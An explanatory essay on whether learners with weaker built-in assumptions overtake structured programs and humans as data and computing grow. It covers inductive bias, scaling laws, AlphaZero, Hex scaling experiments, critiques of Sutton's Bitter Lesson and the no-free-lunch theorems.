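# Whether learning systems with weaker built-in assumptions overtake humans, given enough computing and data

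## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting to examples, rather than following rules a programmer wrote out. Their designers still make many choices in advance. For example, they can give a system for recognising animals in photographs a structure that treats a cat the same way wherever it appears in the image, or they can leave the system to learn this from the pictures. Correct built-in assumptions reduce the amount of data a system needs, but wrong ones make it perform worse, and researchers have long disagreed about how much to build in.

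One widely held view, which Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* made famous, is that learning systems with very few built-in assumptions perform better in the long run. Such a system starts out behind one with many assumptions because it has more to learn, but it catches up and overtakes the other as data and computing power grow. In a stronger version of the argument, it eventually outperforms people too.

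Beating another program and beating a person are different achievements, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A learner with weaker assumptions overtakes one with stronger assumptions as data and computing grow.
2. The error that the weaker-assumption learner would still make at unlimited scale is lower than the error people make.
3. It gets below human error with an amount of data and computing that someone can actually obtain.
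4. What holds on single tasks, each with its own data and its own score, holds for intelligence in general.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A flexible program might overtake a badly designed rival and then level off well short of human performance. Its error rate might be on course to fall below the human rate, but only with more examples than anyone will ever collect. Or it might beat every living chess player and be useless for anything else. A program with a lot of correct built-in structure could also outperform humans without a more flexible program ever overtaking it. "Superhuman" here means better than the best people, not just the average person, on a stated task under a stated measure.

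### Parameters, training and loss

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes a network as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a long list of numbers, the parameters, that control the function's shape. Training starts with random parameter values and repeatedly adjusts them until the function's outputs come close to the right answers on a collection of examples, the training data.

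The procedure makes its adjustments using a score called the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. A program could get a low loss on its training examples by storing them, so the loss that matters is the loss on examples it was not trained on.

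A learning curve plots a system's error on new examples against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, point out that benchmark competitions usually report one number per system, at one training set size, which can't show whether the ranking of two systems would change with more data. The claim depends on whether and where their learning curves cross.

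### A straight line and a flexible curve

Suppose ten measurements are scattered around an unknown curve, and the task is to predict an eleventh. One learner can fit only straight lines, which have two parameters. Another can fit any polynomial up to the eighth degree. With nine parameters for ten points, its curve can pass very close to all of them while swinging up and down in between.

The ten points alone don't determine which prediction to trust, because countless curves pass equally close to them. The choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some explanations over others that fit the same data equally well. The definition goes back to Tom Mitchell. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts that in 1980 he described bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples. Mitchell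 also argued that a learner without any such basis can do no better than memorise, so even a learner with few assumptions must have some. The no-free-lunch theorem later put his argument in more general form.

An inductive bias can be hard or soft. A hard bias rules some solutions out. The straight-line learner, for example, can't draw a curve, even if the truth is curved and it has a billion data points. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, also have a hard bias. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes building one by starting from a network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, deleting most of the connections, and forcing many of the remaining ones to share the same values. The resulting network processes small patches of the image and, in principle, treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears,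 and training can't undo these constraints.

A soft bias is a preference that enough data can override. Wilson's running example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty on its coefficients, where the penalty grows with the power of x that a coefficient multiplies. Training then minimises

misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j², with γ greater than 1,

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. Every curve remains possible, but a wiggly one has to earn its place by fitting the data much better than a plain one. In Wilson's simulations a 15th-degree polynomial with such a penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, on problems of varying complexity and at every size of training set.

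That result suggests that a flexible learner need not start behind. Wilson's penalised polynomial is as flexible as the unpenalised version, yet it performs competitively on small datasets because a good preference provides much of the benefit of a restriction. However, a preference for simplicity suited all of Wilson's test problems, and a learner with the wrong preference would need more data to overcome it.

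### Bias and variance

In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths repeated the line-and-curve comparison on 100 datasets to show where the errors come from. Each dataset had ten noisy points generated from the true function, a quadratic (a curve with a single bend). Griffiths fitted a line, a quadratic and an eighth-degree polynomial to each dataset.

The lines came out much alike from one dataset to the next, and all of them were wrong in the same way. Averaged together, the eighth-degree curves lay close to the truth, but any single one could be wildly off, since each had bent itself to the noise in its own ten points. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias (the gap between the learner's average prediction and the truth) and the second kind variance (the scatter of its predictions around their own average). The expected squared error on a new point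 is then

noise + bias² + variance,

where the noise is the randomness in the measurements themselves. Making a learner more flexible tends to lower its bias and raise its variance. That is the trade-off.

Griffiths distinguishes two meanings of "bias". Statistical bias depends on the true relationship being learned, so a learner that fits only straight lines has a lot of it when that relationship is curved and none when it is straight. Inductive bias is a disposition of the learner and does not depend on the true relationship.

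Griffiths then repeated the exercise with 100 points per dataset instead of ten. The choice between quadratics and eighth-degree polynomials now hardly affected the variance, because there was enough data to determine the curve either way. The straight line gains nothing comparable from extra data, since variance was never its problem. The first step of the argument relies on this mechanism, in which more data reduces the flexible learner's main weakness but not the rigid learner's. But the flexible learner only caught up with the quadratic learner and could not overtake it, because the quadratic learner's assumption was correct.

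Large neural networks contradict the older textbook claim that adding parameters past some point must make predictions worse. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, review a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak at the size where the model can just fit every training example exactly, and then falls again. They reproduce this pattern with polynomials. Past the peak, infinitely many curves fit the training points perfectly, and the usual training method, if it starts from zero, finds the one with the smallest coefficients. With a standard way of scaling the polynomials, small coefficients mean mostly low-degree terms, so the program favors simple curves without being explicitly programmed to do so.

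The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how strong a learner's assumptions are. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate over language models and linguistics, likewise argues that what large networks learn generally depends more on soft constraints within the space of possible solutions than on the outer limits of that space. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) adds that most modern training techniques introduce several soft biases at once. When someone describes a large network as having weak assumptions, it is safest to take this to mean that it has few hard assumptions.

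### The form of a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as model size, data or computing grows. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss floor, the loss that remains however large N and D become. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training.

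A and B are coefficients, so halving B halves the data term whether the model sees a million tokens or a trillion. The exponents a and b set how fast the terms shrink. If b is 0.5, halving the data term takes four times the data; if b is 0.25, it takes sixteen times. Improving the coefficient is therefore like having a fixed multiple of the data, while improving the exponent is like having a multiple that grows with scale. If the floors are equal, a learner with a better exponent eventually overtakes one that is ahead only on its coefficient. If the floors differ, the learner with the lower floor eventually gets ahead, whatever the coefficients and exponents are.

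Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives about 0.08 for the size term and 0.16 for the data term, so on this fit the floor of 1.69 made up nearly nine-tenths of the model's loss.

The formula doesn't include computing, but training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of computing must be split between size and data. With the best split, the loss above the floor is proportional to computing raised to the power −ab/(a+b), which is about −0.15 with these values. Halving the loss above the floor would then take around ninety times as much computing. Measurements are needed to determine whether a different architecture would improve the exponents or only the coefficients.

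The step about human error depends heavily on what the floor, E, consists of. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next token that even an ideal predictor would have. If E contained nothing else, every learner trained on the same text would have the same floor, but fitted floors differ. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to models that generate text by gradually restoring corrupted passages, and reports exponents similar to those of left-to-right models but a higher floor.

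Lavie and colleagues split a learner's error into four parts: noise that nobody can remove, error because the learner can't represent the truth, error from too few examples, and error from imperfect training. Scale reduces the last two, and also the second as long as a bigger model can represent more. But scale doesn't let a learner represent what a wrong hard bias excludes, so the error from that exclusion remains, along with the noise.

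The formula summarizes measurements, and no theory guarantees that it holds outside the tested range. It remains useful in practice, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still fits the same five numbers. However, Lavie and colleagues warn that the exponents change with how the data is prepared, and that the form itself may partly result from overly constrained fitting. Viering and Loog found that a power law with a floor often describes learning curves well, but that no single form describes them all. Performance sometimes gets worse with more data.

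### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for one task and assumes that the models are large enough for only the amount of data, D, to affect their error. A structured learner, whose assumptions are helpful but partly wrong, has error 0.10 + 2/D^0.5. A flexible learner has error 0.02 + 4/D^0.25. Its floor, the error that remains however much data it gets, is lower, but its coefficient is larger and its exponent smaller, so it needs more data to get close to that floor. A third learner, whose assumptions are exactly right for the task, has error 2/D^0.5, with no floor.

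| Training examples | Structured, partly wrong | Flexible | Structured, exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.120 | 0.420 | 0.020 |
| 1 million | 0.102 | 0.146 | 0.002 |
| 6 million | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.0008 |
| 100 million | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.0002 |
| 316 million | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.0001 |
| 10 billion | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.00002 |

At 10,000 examples, the flexible learner has more than three times the error of the partly wrong learner. Their errors are equal when 0.08x² − 4x + 2 = 0, where x = D^0.25. One solution is x ≈ 49.5, or about 6 million examples, and the other falls below a single example. Above about 6 million examples, the flexible learner always has the lower error, so the first step of the argument holds for this pair.

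The flexible learner can overtake the structured program and still do worse than people. If people make an error of 0.05 on the task, both programs make twice that error when the flexible learner overtakes the structured one. The flexible learner needs about 316 million examples to reach 0.05, roughly fifty times as many as it needs to overtake the structured program. If only 100 million examples exist, its error stops at 0.06, which is well below the structured program's but still above a person's. If people make an error of 0.01, the flexible learner cannot match them with any amount of data, because its error never falls below 0.02.

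The third learner, whose assumptions are exactly right, is never overtaken. It matches the human with an error of 0.05 after 1,600 examples and the human with an error of 0.01 after 40,000, so here a machine can become superhuman without the flexible learner's help. Real tasks usually contain some noise, which keeps any learner from reaching zero error. If noise adds 0.02 to the third learner's error, it still leads at every dataset size, although its lead shrinks towards zero. People could then reach an error of 0.01 only if they had information missing from the programs' input. Much of the disagreement about built-in structure is over how often real assumptions resemble the third learner's rather than the first's.

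Crossings of this kind also occur outside invented examples. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares two simple methods of sorting examples into two classes. Naive Bayes assumes that, within a class, the features of an example are independent of one another, as if the words in a spam message had no bearing on each other. Logistic regression makes no such assumption and fits the boundary between the classes directly. Both draw the same kind of straight boundary, so the difference between them is the independence assumption. Ng and Jordan proved that logistic regression's final error is at least as low as that of naive Bayes. They also showed that, under certain conditions, naive Bayes gets close to its own final error with a number of examples that grows only as the logarithm of the number of features. For logistic regression, the general bound on that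 number grows in proportion to the number of features. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the contrast to problems with more than two classes.

The curves crossed on seven of the 15 small datasets in Ng and Jordan's experiments, by Viering and Loog's count. Viering and Loog think the strongest evidence is a later comparison of logistic regression, here the simpler method, with decision trees. The curves crossed on 15 of its 36 datasets, and decision trees did better on the larger samples. These results support the pattern but don't establish a general rule. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, used their own experiments and simulations to question how reliable Ng and Jordan's two regimes are.

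In datasets without a crossing, it is hard to tell whether the simpler method's assumptions were good enough to keep it ahead or the data ran out first. Fitting a formula to the early part of the curve and extending it may not settle the question, because the early part contains little information about the floor. In the invented example, the floor makes up less than a twentieth of the flexible learner's error at 10,000 examples, and a small mistake in estimating it there would be enough to reverse the conclusion about whether the learner ever beats a person.

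## The case that general methods win as computing grows

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, such as winning a game. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), his short essay on what 70 years of AI research have taught, starts from the exponential fall in the cost of computing over decades. Sutton argues that most researchers work as if the computing available to them were fixed. If it were, adding their own knowledge of the task would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing becomes available, which benefits the programs that can use it.

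Sutton finds the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build what they know about a task into a program. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run, though, the program stops improving, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computing. Sutton thinks built-in knowledge gets in the way partly because adding it takes time away from making better use of computing, and partly because it complicates programs in ways that make general methods harder to apply.

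The general methods he means are search and learning. A search program examines where many possible courses of action lead. Both methods can use almost any amount of computing, because a chess program, for example, can always examine more positions or play more practice games, even if people have no new chess knowledge to add.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching a huge number of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more computation beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learn from images later performed much better.

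His advice goes further than these examples support. He wants researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and to build in only the methods that can discover such things. The history of chess and speech mostly shows what happens to rules of thumb, such as a grandmaster's sense of what a pawn is worth. A program that relies on such a rule resembles the partly wrong structured learner in the worked example above. But a symmetry can be exactly true. If the rules of a game stay the same when the board is rotated, a program that assumes this loses nothing by doing so, no matter how much data it has.

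### The scaling hypothesis

Sutton's essay addresses which methods tend to win but leaves open how capable those methods will become. The writer Gwern Branwen took up that question in May 2020, the month OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word of internet text. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it.

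In *The scaling hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) took this as support for an old and unpopular idea, the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once. Branwen attributes a weaker version to the AI company DeepMind, in which each component of an intelligent system can scale, but people still have to invent the components one by one.

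Branwen argues that learning to predict text could lead to something like general intelligence, because a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what they understand. A model's error can be measured in bits per character, where random guessing scores 8. During training, learning how common each letter is lowers the error to around 5, learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it below 3. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. The remaining mistakes are rare and hard to fix. Choosing the wrong pronoun for "Janelle" is an error that any reader would notice, but fixing it lowers the average by less than 0.02 bits. People get to about 0.7 bits on the same task. Branwen infers that the last few tenths of a bit between a good model and a person contain most of what we would call reasoning and common sense.

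If the argument works, it covers two of the four steps together, by putting human and machine performance on one scale and treating text prediction as a single task that contains most others. It is most vulnerable at the step about obtainable data and computing, as Branwen recognised. He worried that closing the gap might take more text than exists, or that models might use up their capacity on facts and never learn the harder material.

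*The Scaling Hypothesis* also contains a numerical extrapolation. It uses the formula

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is training computing in petaflop/s-days (one of these is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second). GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73, and a thousand times as much computing would give 1.24. Unlike the later fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, this formula has no loss floor, though Branwen did allow that the curve might bend at some point.

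Branwen was much less definite about abilities. He asked what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do, and answered that he didn't know and that, as far as he could tell, nobody did. But he did expect new abilities to keep appearing, while a sceptical post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, forecast that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Branwen's expectation has held up far better. He was wrong about how people would respond, however. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an "arms race", and in a note added to the essay in October 2025 he conceded that it roughly did.

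Language models are an awkward test of Sutton's view because they learn from human writing, and Sutton has questioned whether they count as an example of it. Board games don't have this problem because a program can generate its own data by playing.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs are the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when researchers remove human knowledge from a system. The series began with Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a 19×19 board and try to surround territory. Go has far more possible moves per position than chess, and computers took about 20 years longer to beat the best human players at it.

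The original AlphaGo first studied 30 million moves by expert players and then improved by playing against itself, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. It went on to defeat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, differed in four ways, according to a summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). It learned only from games against itself, starting with random moves. Its input was just the stones on the board, with no hand-made features. It had one neural network where AlphaGo had two, and its search was simpler. DeepMind kept the rules of Go, the tree search (a method of exploring possible continuations) and the convolutional layers. It also kept the assumption that Go's rules don't change under rotation or reflection, so AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight versions of every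 position.

AlphaGo Zero's training took about three days and 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulated continuations before each move, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. The program learned standard openings and tactics on its own, though in an unusual order. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

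The score shows that a program can reach this level without human games. But the network and the search changed at the same time, so it's unclear from the score how much the human games had limited AlphaGo.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns. The network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Before moving, the program simulates 800 continuations. It favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network considers likely, and that have led to good positions so far. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is normally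 better than p because it draws on looking ahead. The program plays the game out using π and records the actual result, z. Training then minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result, and the middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The last term penalises large parameters, so it is a soft bias like the penalty in Wilson's polynomials. As the network improves, the search improves too, which gives the network better targets.

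In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. Stockfish scored positions using features devised by human experts, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. It also had an opening book, a table of solved endgames, and many chess-specific rules for deciding which lines to search. AlphaZero had none of this, but it did have the rules, an input and output format shaped like the board, the typical number of legal moves, and a limit on the length of games. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design, and nearly the same settings, for all three games, but trained a separate network for each.

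| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent in the final match | Stockfish | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training |
| AlphaZero's result over 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after four hours of training. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the network, so the four hours took more than 20,000 chip-hours. The two programs didn't have equal computing power in their match. AlphaZero ran on four of these chips and Stockfish on 64 threads of ordinary processors. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million.

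Some smaller results in the same work are more informative about built-in assumptions than the match scores. Because chess isn't symmetric, AlphaZero didn't use rotations or reflections, even in Go, yet it still beat AlphaGo Zero, which did. But AlphaZero also learned from more than four times as many games, and the extra data may have made up for the missing assumption, so the win doesn't show that the assumption was a handicap. Silver and colleagues also tried replacing the board-shaped format for chess and shogi moves with a plain list. Training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical, as if the change had affected the coefficient but not the floor.

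Convolutional layers also suit chess less well than Go, since a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero won anyway, so a hard bias that fit the game imperfectly didn't prevent strong play at this scale.

When Silver and colleagues increased the thinking time per move, AlphaZero's rating rose more than Stockfish's or Elmo's. This is the strongest evidence for Sutton's view, which predicts that the advantage of general methods will grow with computing.

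Stockfish and AlphaZero differ in almost every component, including their search methods, so Econlib, an economics website, was too generous when it called game-playing AI "a clean natural experiment" in a 2026 look back at Sutton's essay. To test whether chess knowledge holds a program back in the long run, someone would have to add it to AlphaZero and see whether the program got worse with scale. Silver and colleagues thought that some of Stockfish's techniques would probably improve AlphaZero, but they left them out to keep the approach pure.

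Silver and colleagues also review earlier attempts, which show how long a general method can trail. NeuroChess, a 1995 program with a learned evaluation, won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program. Twenty years later, a program called Giraffe had learned to play at about the level of an international master, still well short of the best conventional programs. The kind of tree search AlphaZero uses had also done much worse than conventional search in chess until Silver's team combined it with a deep network. Results before 2017 gave good reason to expect handcrafted chess programs to stay ahead.

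### How strength grows with computing

DeepMind's matches compare finished programs, so they don't give a formula for how playing strength depends on computing. Fitting one takes many training runs at different scales. That would be very expensive in Go, so Andy Jones, a researcher in London, used the simpler game of Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

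In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other in about 700 million games to calculate their Elo ratings. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

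Between random play and perfect play, ten times the computing added about 500 Elo points on every size of board. A player with twice its opponent's computing therefore won about two-thirds of the time. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. He says this may be a coincidence. Play improved smoothly as computing grew, and results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

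Jones also found that search and learning can substitute for each other. A model trained with ten times as much computing needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to perform equally well.

On a 9×9 Hex board, Jones got perfect play from a fully connected network with two layers of 512 neurons and no convolutions, in under three hours on one graphics card. So at least at this size, a Hex learner can do without the main hard bias that AlphaZero kept. However, MoHex, a conventional program, already played perfectly on these boards, so the flexible learner could only match it. Jones didn't measure how a more structured learner scales, so his study can't show whether one would overtake the other as computing grows.

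In Jones's experiments, perfect play required about seven times as much computing for each step up in board size. If that rate continued from 9×9 to 19×19, the computing needed would grow by a factor of around 280 million. Jones tested nothing that large, and beating people takes much less than perfect play. Still, steady improvement with computing doesn't guarantee success on harder problems if the computing they require grows faster than the supply.

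### Objections to the historical record

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the successes Sutton cites still depend on human ingenuity, now applied elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in an image, because learning this from scratch would multiply the training needed. People also choose the architecture for each problem, set up the training, and label the data. Brooks considers labelling millions of images for a network to learn from as much a way of building in knowledge as programming it directly.

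Sutton had partly conceded this when he wrote that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances. These are few, but they are still built-in assumptions. Some later image networks don't use convolution at all. The better reply is that design work for a single task differs from design work that serves many. Stockfish's knowledge of pawns is useless in Go, whereas AlphaZero's design worked in three games with hardly any adjustment. One commenter on Brooks's post suggested that built-in knowledge is good if it rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, but added that it isn't at all obvious how to do this.

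Brooks also disputes the premise about falling computing costs. He reports that some chip designers saw the doubling time for computing on a single chip going from one year to twenty. The scientist Michael Nielsen was more optimistic in his notes on Sutton's essay. He guessed that computing per unit of cost might still improve a millionfold or more over the next few decades, and he expected many organisations to become willing to spend millions of dollars on training a network. Spending has since grown enormously, and Econlib puts private AI investment in the US at potentially more than $100 billion a year. But Sutton's essay relies on falling prices, which can in principle continue for as long as engineers keep finding improvements, whereas growth in budgets is limited by the size of the economy.

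Brooks also worried that specialised chips would tie the field to particular network designs. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, later named a broader version of this concern the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks benefited from graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games but which happened to be good at the arithmetic that networks need. A defender of Sutton can answer that he recommends making good use of whatever computing is available. I think the objection still has force against a stronger reading of the history.

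If a more structured method lost because it needed arithmetic that graphics chips do slowly, its loss is only weak evidence that its assumptions were wrong.

Nielsen's main point is that Deep Blue, Sutton's chess example, combined search with human chess knowledge. It searched up to about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature concerned the value of a rook when the pawn in front of it might soon move out of the way by capturing something. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critical to the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that an AlphaZero-style program built in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. Sutton's claim that general methods "ultimately" win therefore gives little guidance to someone choosing a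 method for the next five or ten years.

Sutton's choice of examples is also open to question, because all four are fields in which general methods had already won. Nielsen notes that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and that in factoring large whole numbers, better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster chips. Excluding these because they aren't AI problems risks defining AI as whatever hand-built methods do badly. And if human knowledge still wins in some field, a supporter can always say that the long run hasn't arrived yet.

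Predictions made in advance are the best answer to this charge. Sutton published his essay more than a year before GPT-3, and Branwen published his expectations before anyone had trained the much larger models that followed. Both predictions held up well. But these are only two overlapping cases, both from language, where human knowledge enters through the data.

### Programs against people

In chess, shogi and Go, programs that used human knowledge beat top human players before more general learners appeared, which is not the order of events in the popular argument. A chess program full of human knowledge beat the world champion in 1997, and programs of that kind kept improving for two decades before AlphaZero overtook them. The order was the same in shogi, although conventional programs had only recently beaten human champions when AlphaZero arrived. In Go, the program that defeated Lee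 Sedol had studied human games, and AlphaGo Zero later showed that this was unnecessary. People have since found ways to beat some superhuman Go programs. Jones reports that computers passed people on large Hex boards only in 2020.

For speech and vision, Sutton compares programs with other programs and gives no human scores. His history therefore supports the first step of the argument in several fields, at least where the losing program relied on experts' rules of thumb. It supports the steps about human error and obtainable data mainly in board games. Unlike in most other tasks, the rules there can be programmed exactly, the program can generate as many practice games as its computing allows, and the result of each game is always known.

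The results in games give little support for extending the claim from single tasks to general intelligence. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network AlphaZero trained for chess cannot play Go well. The same learning procedure works for both games, but it has to start again from random moves for each new one.

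## The no-free-lunch theorem and the case that every learner needs assumptions

Sutton wants researchers to build in as few assumptions as possible, but every learner needs some. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, gave a mathematical form to something close to Mitchell's argument that a learner without preferences can only memorise. General methods have won widely, which would be hard to explain if the theorems proved, as people often claim, that every problem needs its own specially designed learner.

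### Wolpert's theorem

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl. The learner has to predict which kinds are tasty. Suppose it has seen the labels of six kinds, and none was tasty. Only four of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight kinds agree with those six labels, one for each way of labelling the other two.

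| Seventh kind is really | Eighth kind is really | Correct guesses by a rule that predicts "not tasty" for both | Correct guesses by a rule that predicts "not tasty", then "tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not tasty | not tasty | 2 | 1 |
| not tasty | tasty | 1 | 2 |
| tasty | not tasty | 1 | 0 |
| tasty | tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 |

If the four completions are equally likely, every possible pair of guesses gets one of its two guesses right on average, because it is completely right under one completion, completely wrong under another, and half right under the other two. The rule that continues the pattern in the data therefore does no better on average than the rule that breaks it.

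Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that every learning rule has the same average error on inputs missing from its training set, if the average covers all possible ways the world could label those inputs and weights each equally. For a task with two classes, that average is 1/2, whatever the learning rule and training set.

Cross-validation is a standard way of choosing between learning methods. A researcher sets aside part of the data, tries each method on it, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most errors. Wolpert showed that, on his average, the two procedures do equally well.

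The result depends on counting each prediction as either right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) noted that with other scores, such as squared error, some algorithms do better than others even without assumptions about the task. But a better score need not come from learning. If the labels are random zeros and ones, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a lower squared error than one that guesses 0 or 1, even though it hasn't learned anything.

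The equal weighting is controversial because it makes every unseen label a coin flip, however many examples the learner has seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early reply by Rao and colleagues, who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Unsurprisingly, all learners do equally badly there.

Wolpert argued that people need assumptions to justify believing that their algorithm suits the real world, though he stressed that he wasn't claiming all algorithms perform equally well in practice. The philosopher David Hume had raised much the same problem of justification in the 1700s. The sun has risen every day so far, but this is evidence about tomorrow only if the future resembles the past, and our only evidence for that comes from the past too.

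Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert also needs to justify his equal weights. The weights amount to certainty that nothing can be learned from experience, even though they may look neutral, and he gives no good reason to accept them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept that any rule that goes from data alone to predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. This weaker claim doesn't depend on the weights.

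### A task that defeats each learner

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves a precise version of this weaker claim. For any learner that sorts inputs into two classes, and any number of training examples below half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some rule performs perfectly but on which the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more.

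The proof is short enough to follow in full:

1. Pick 2m inputs, make them all equally likely to come up, and label each one by flipping a coin.
2. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of these inputs. The coin flips for the other half are independent of everything it has seen, so it gets half of those wrong on average. Its average error over all 2m inputs is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
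3. If the error averages at least 1/4 over all possible labellings, there must be at least one particular labelling for which the learner's expected error is 1/4 or more. That labelling is the hard task.
4. The error can't be more than 1. If the learner had less than a one-in-seven chance of an error of 1/8 or more, its expected error would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8, which is exactly 1/4. So the chance must be at least one in seven.

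Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has since written the theorem out in a formal language that a computer can check.

A trivial learner can succeed on the hard task by ignoring the data and always outputting the correct labelling, if its designer already knows it. A more interesting learner has a list of a million candidate labellings, one of them correct, and picks any that fits its examples. By a standard formula, about 150 examples give it a 99% chance of an error below 1/8. A list a thousand times longer would need only about 55 more, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the list's length. This shows how useful a hard bias can be, but the guarantee disappears if the correct labelling isn't on the list.

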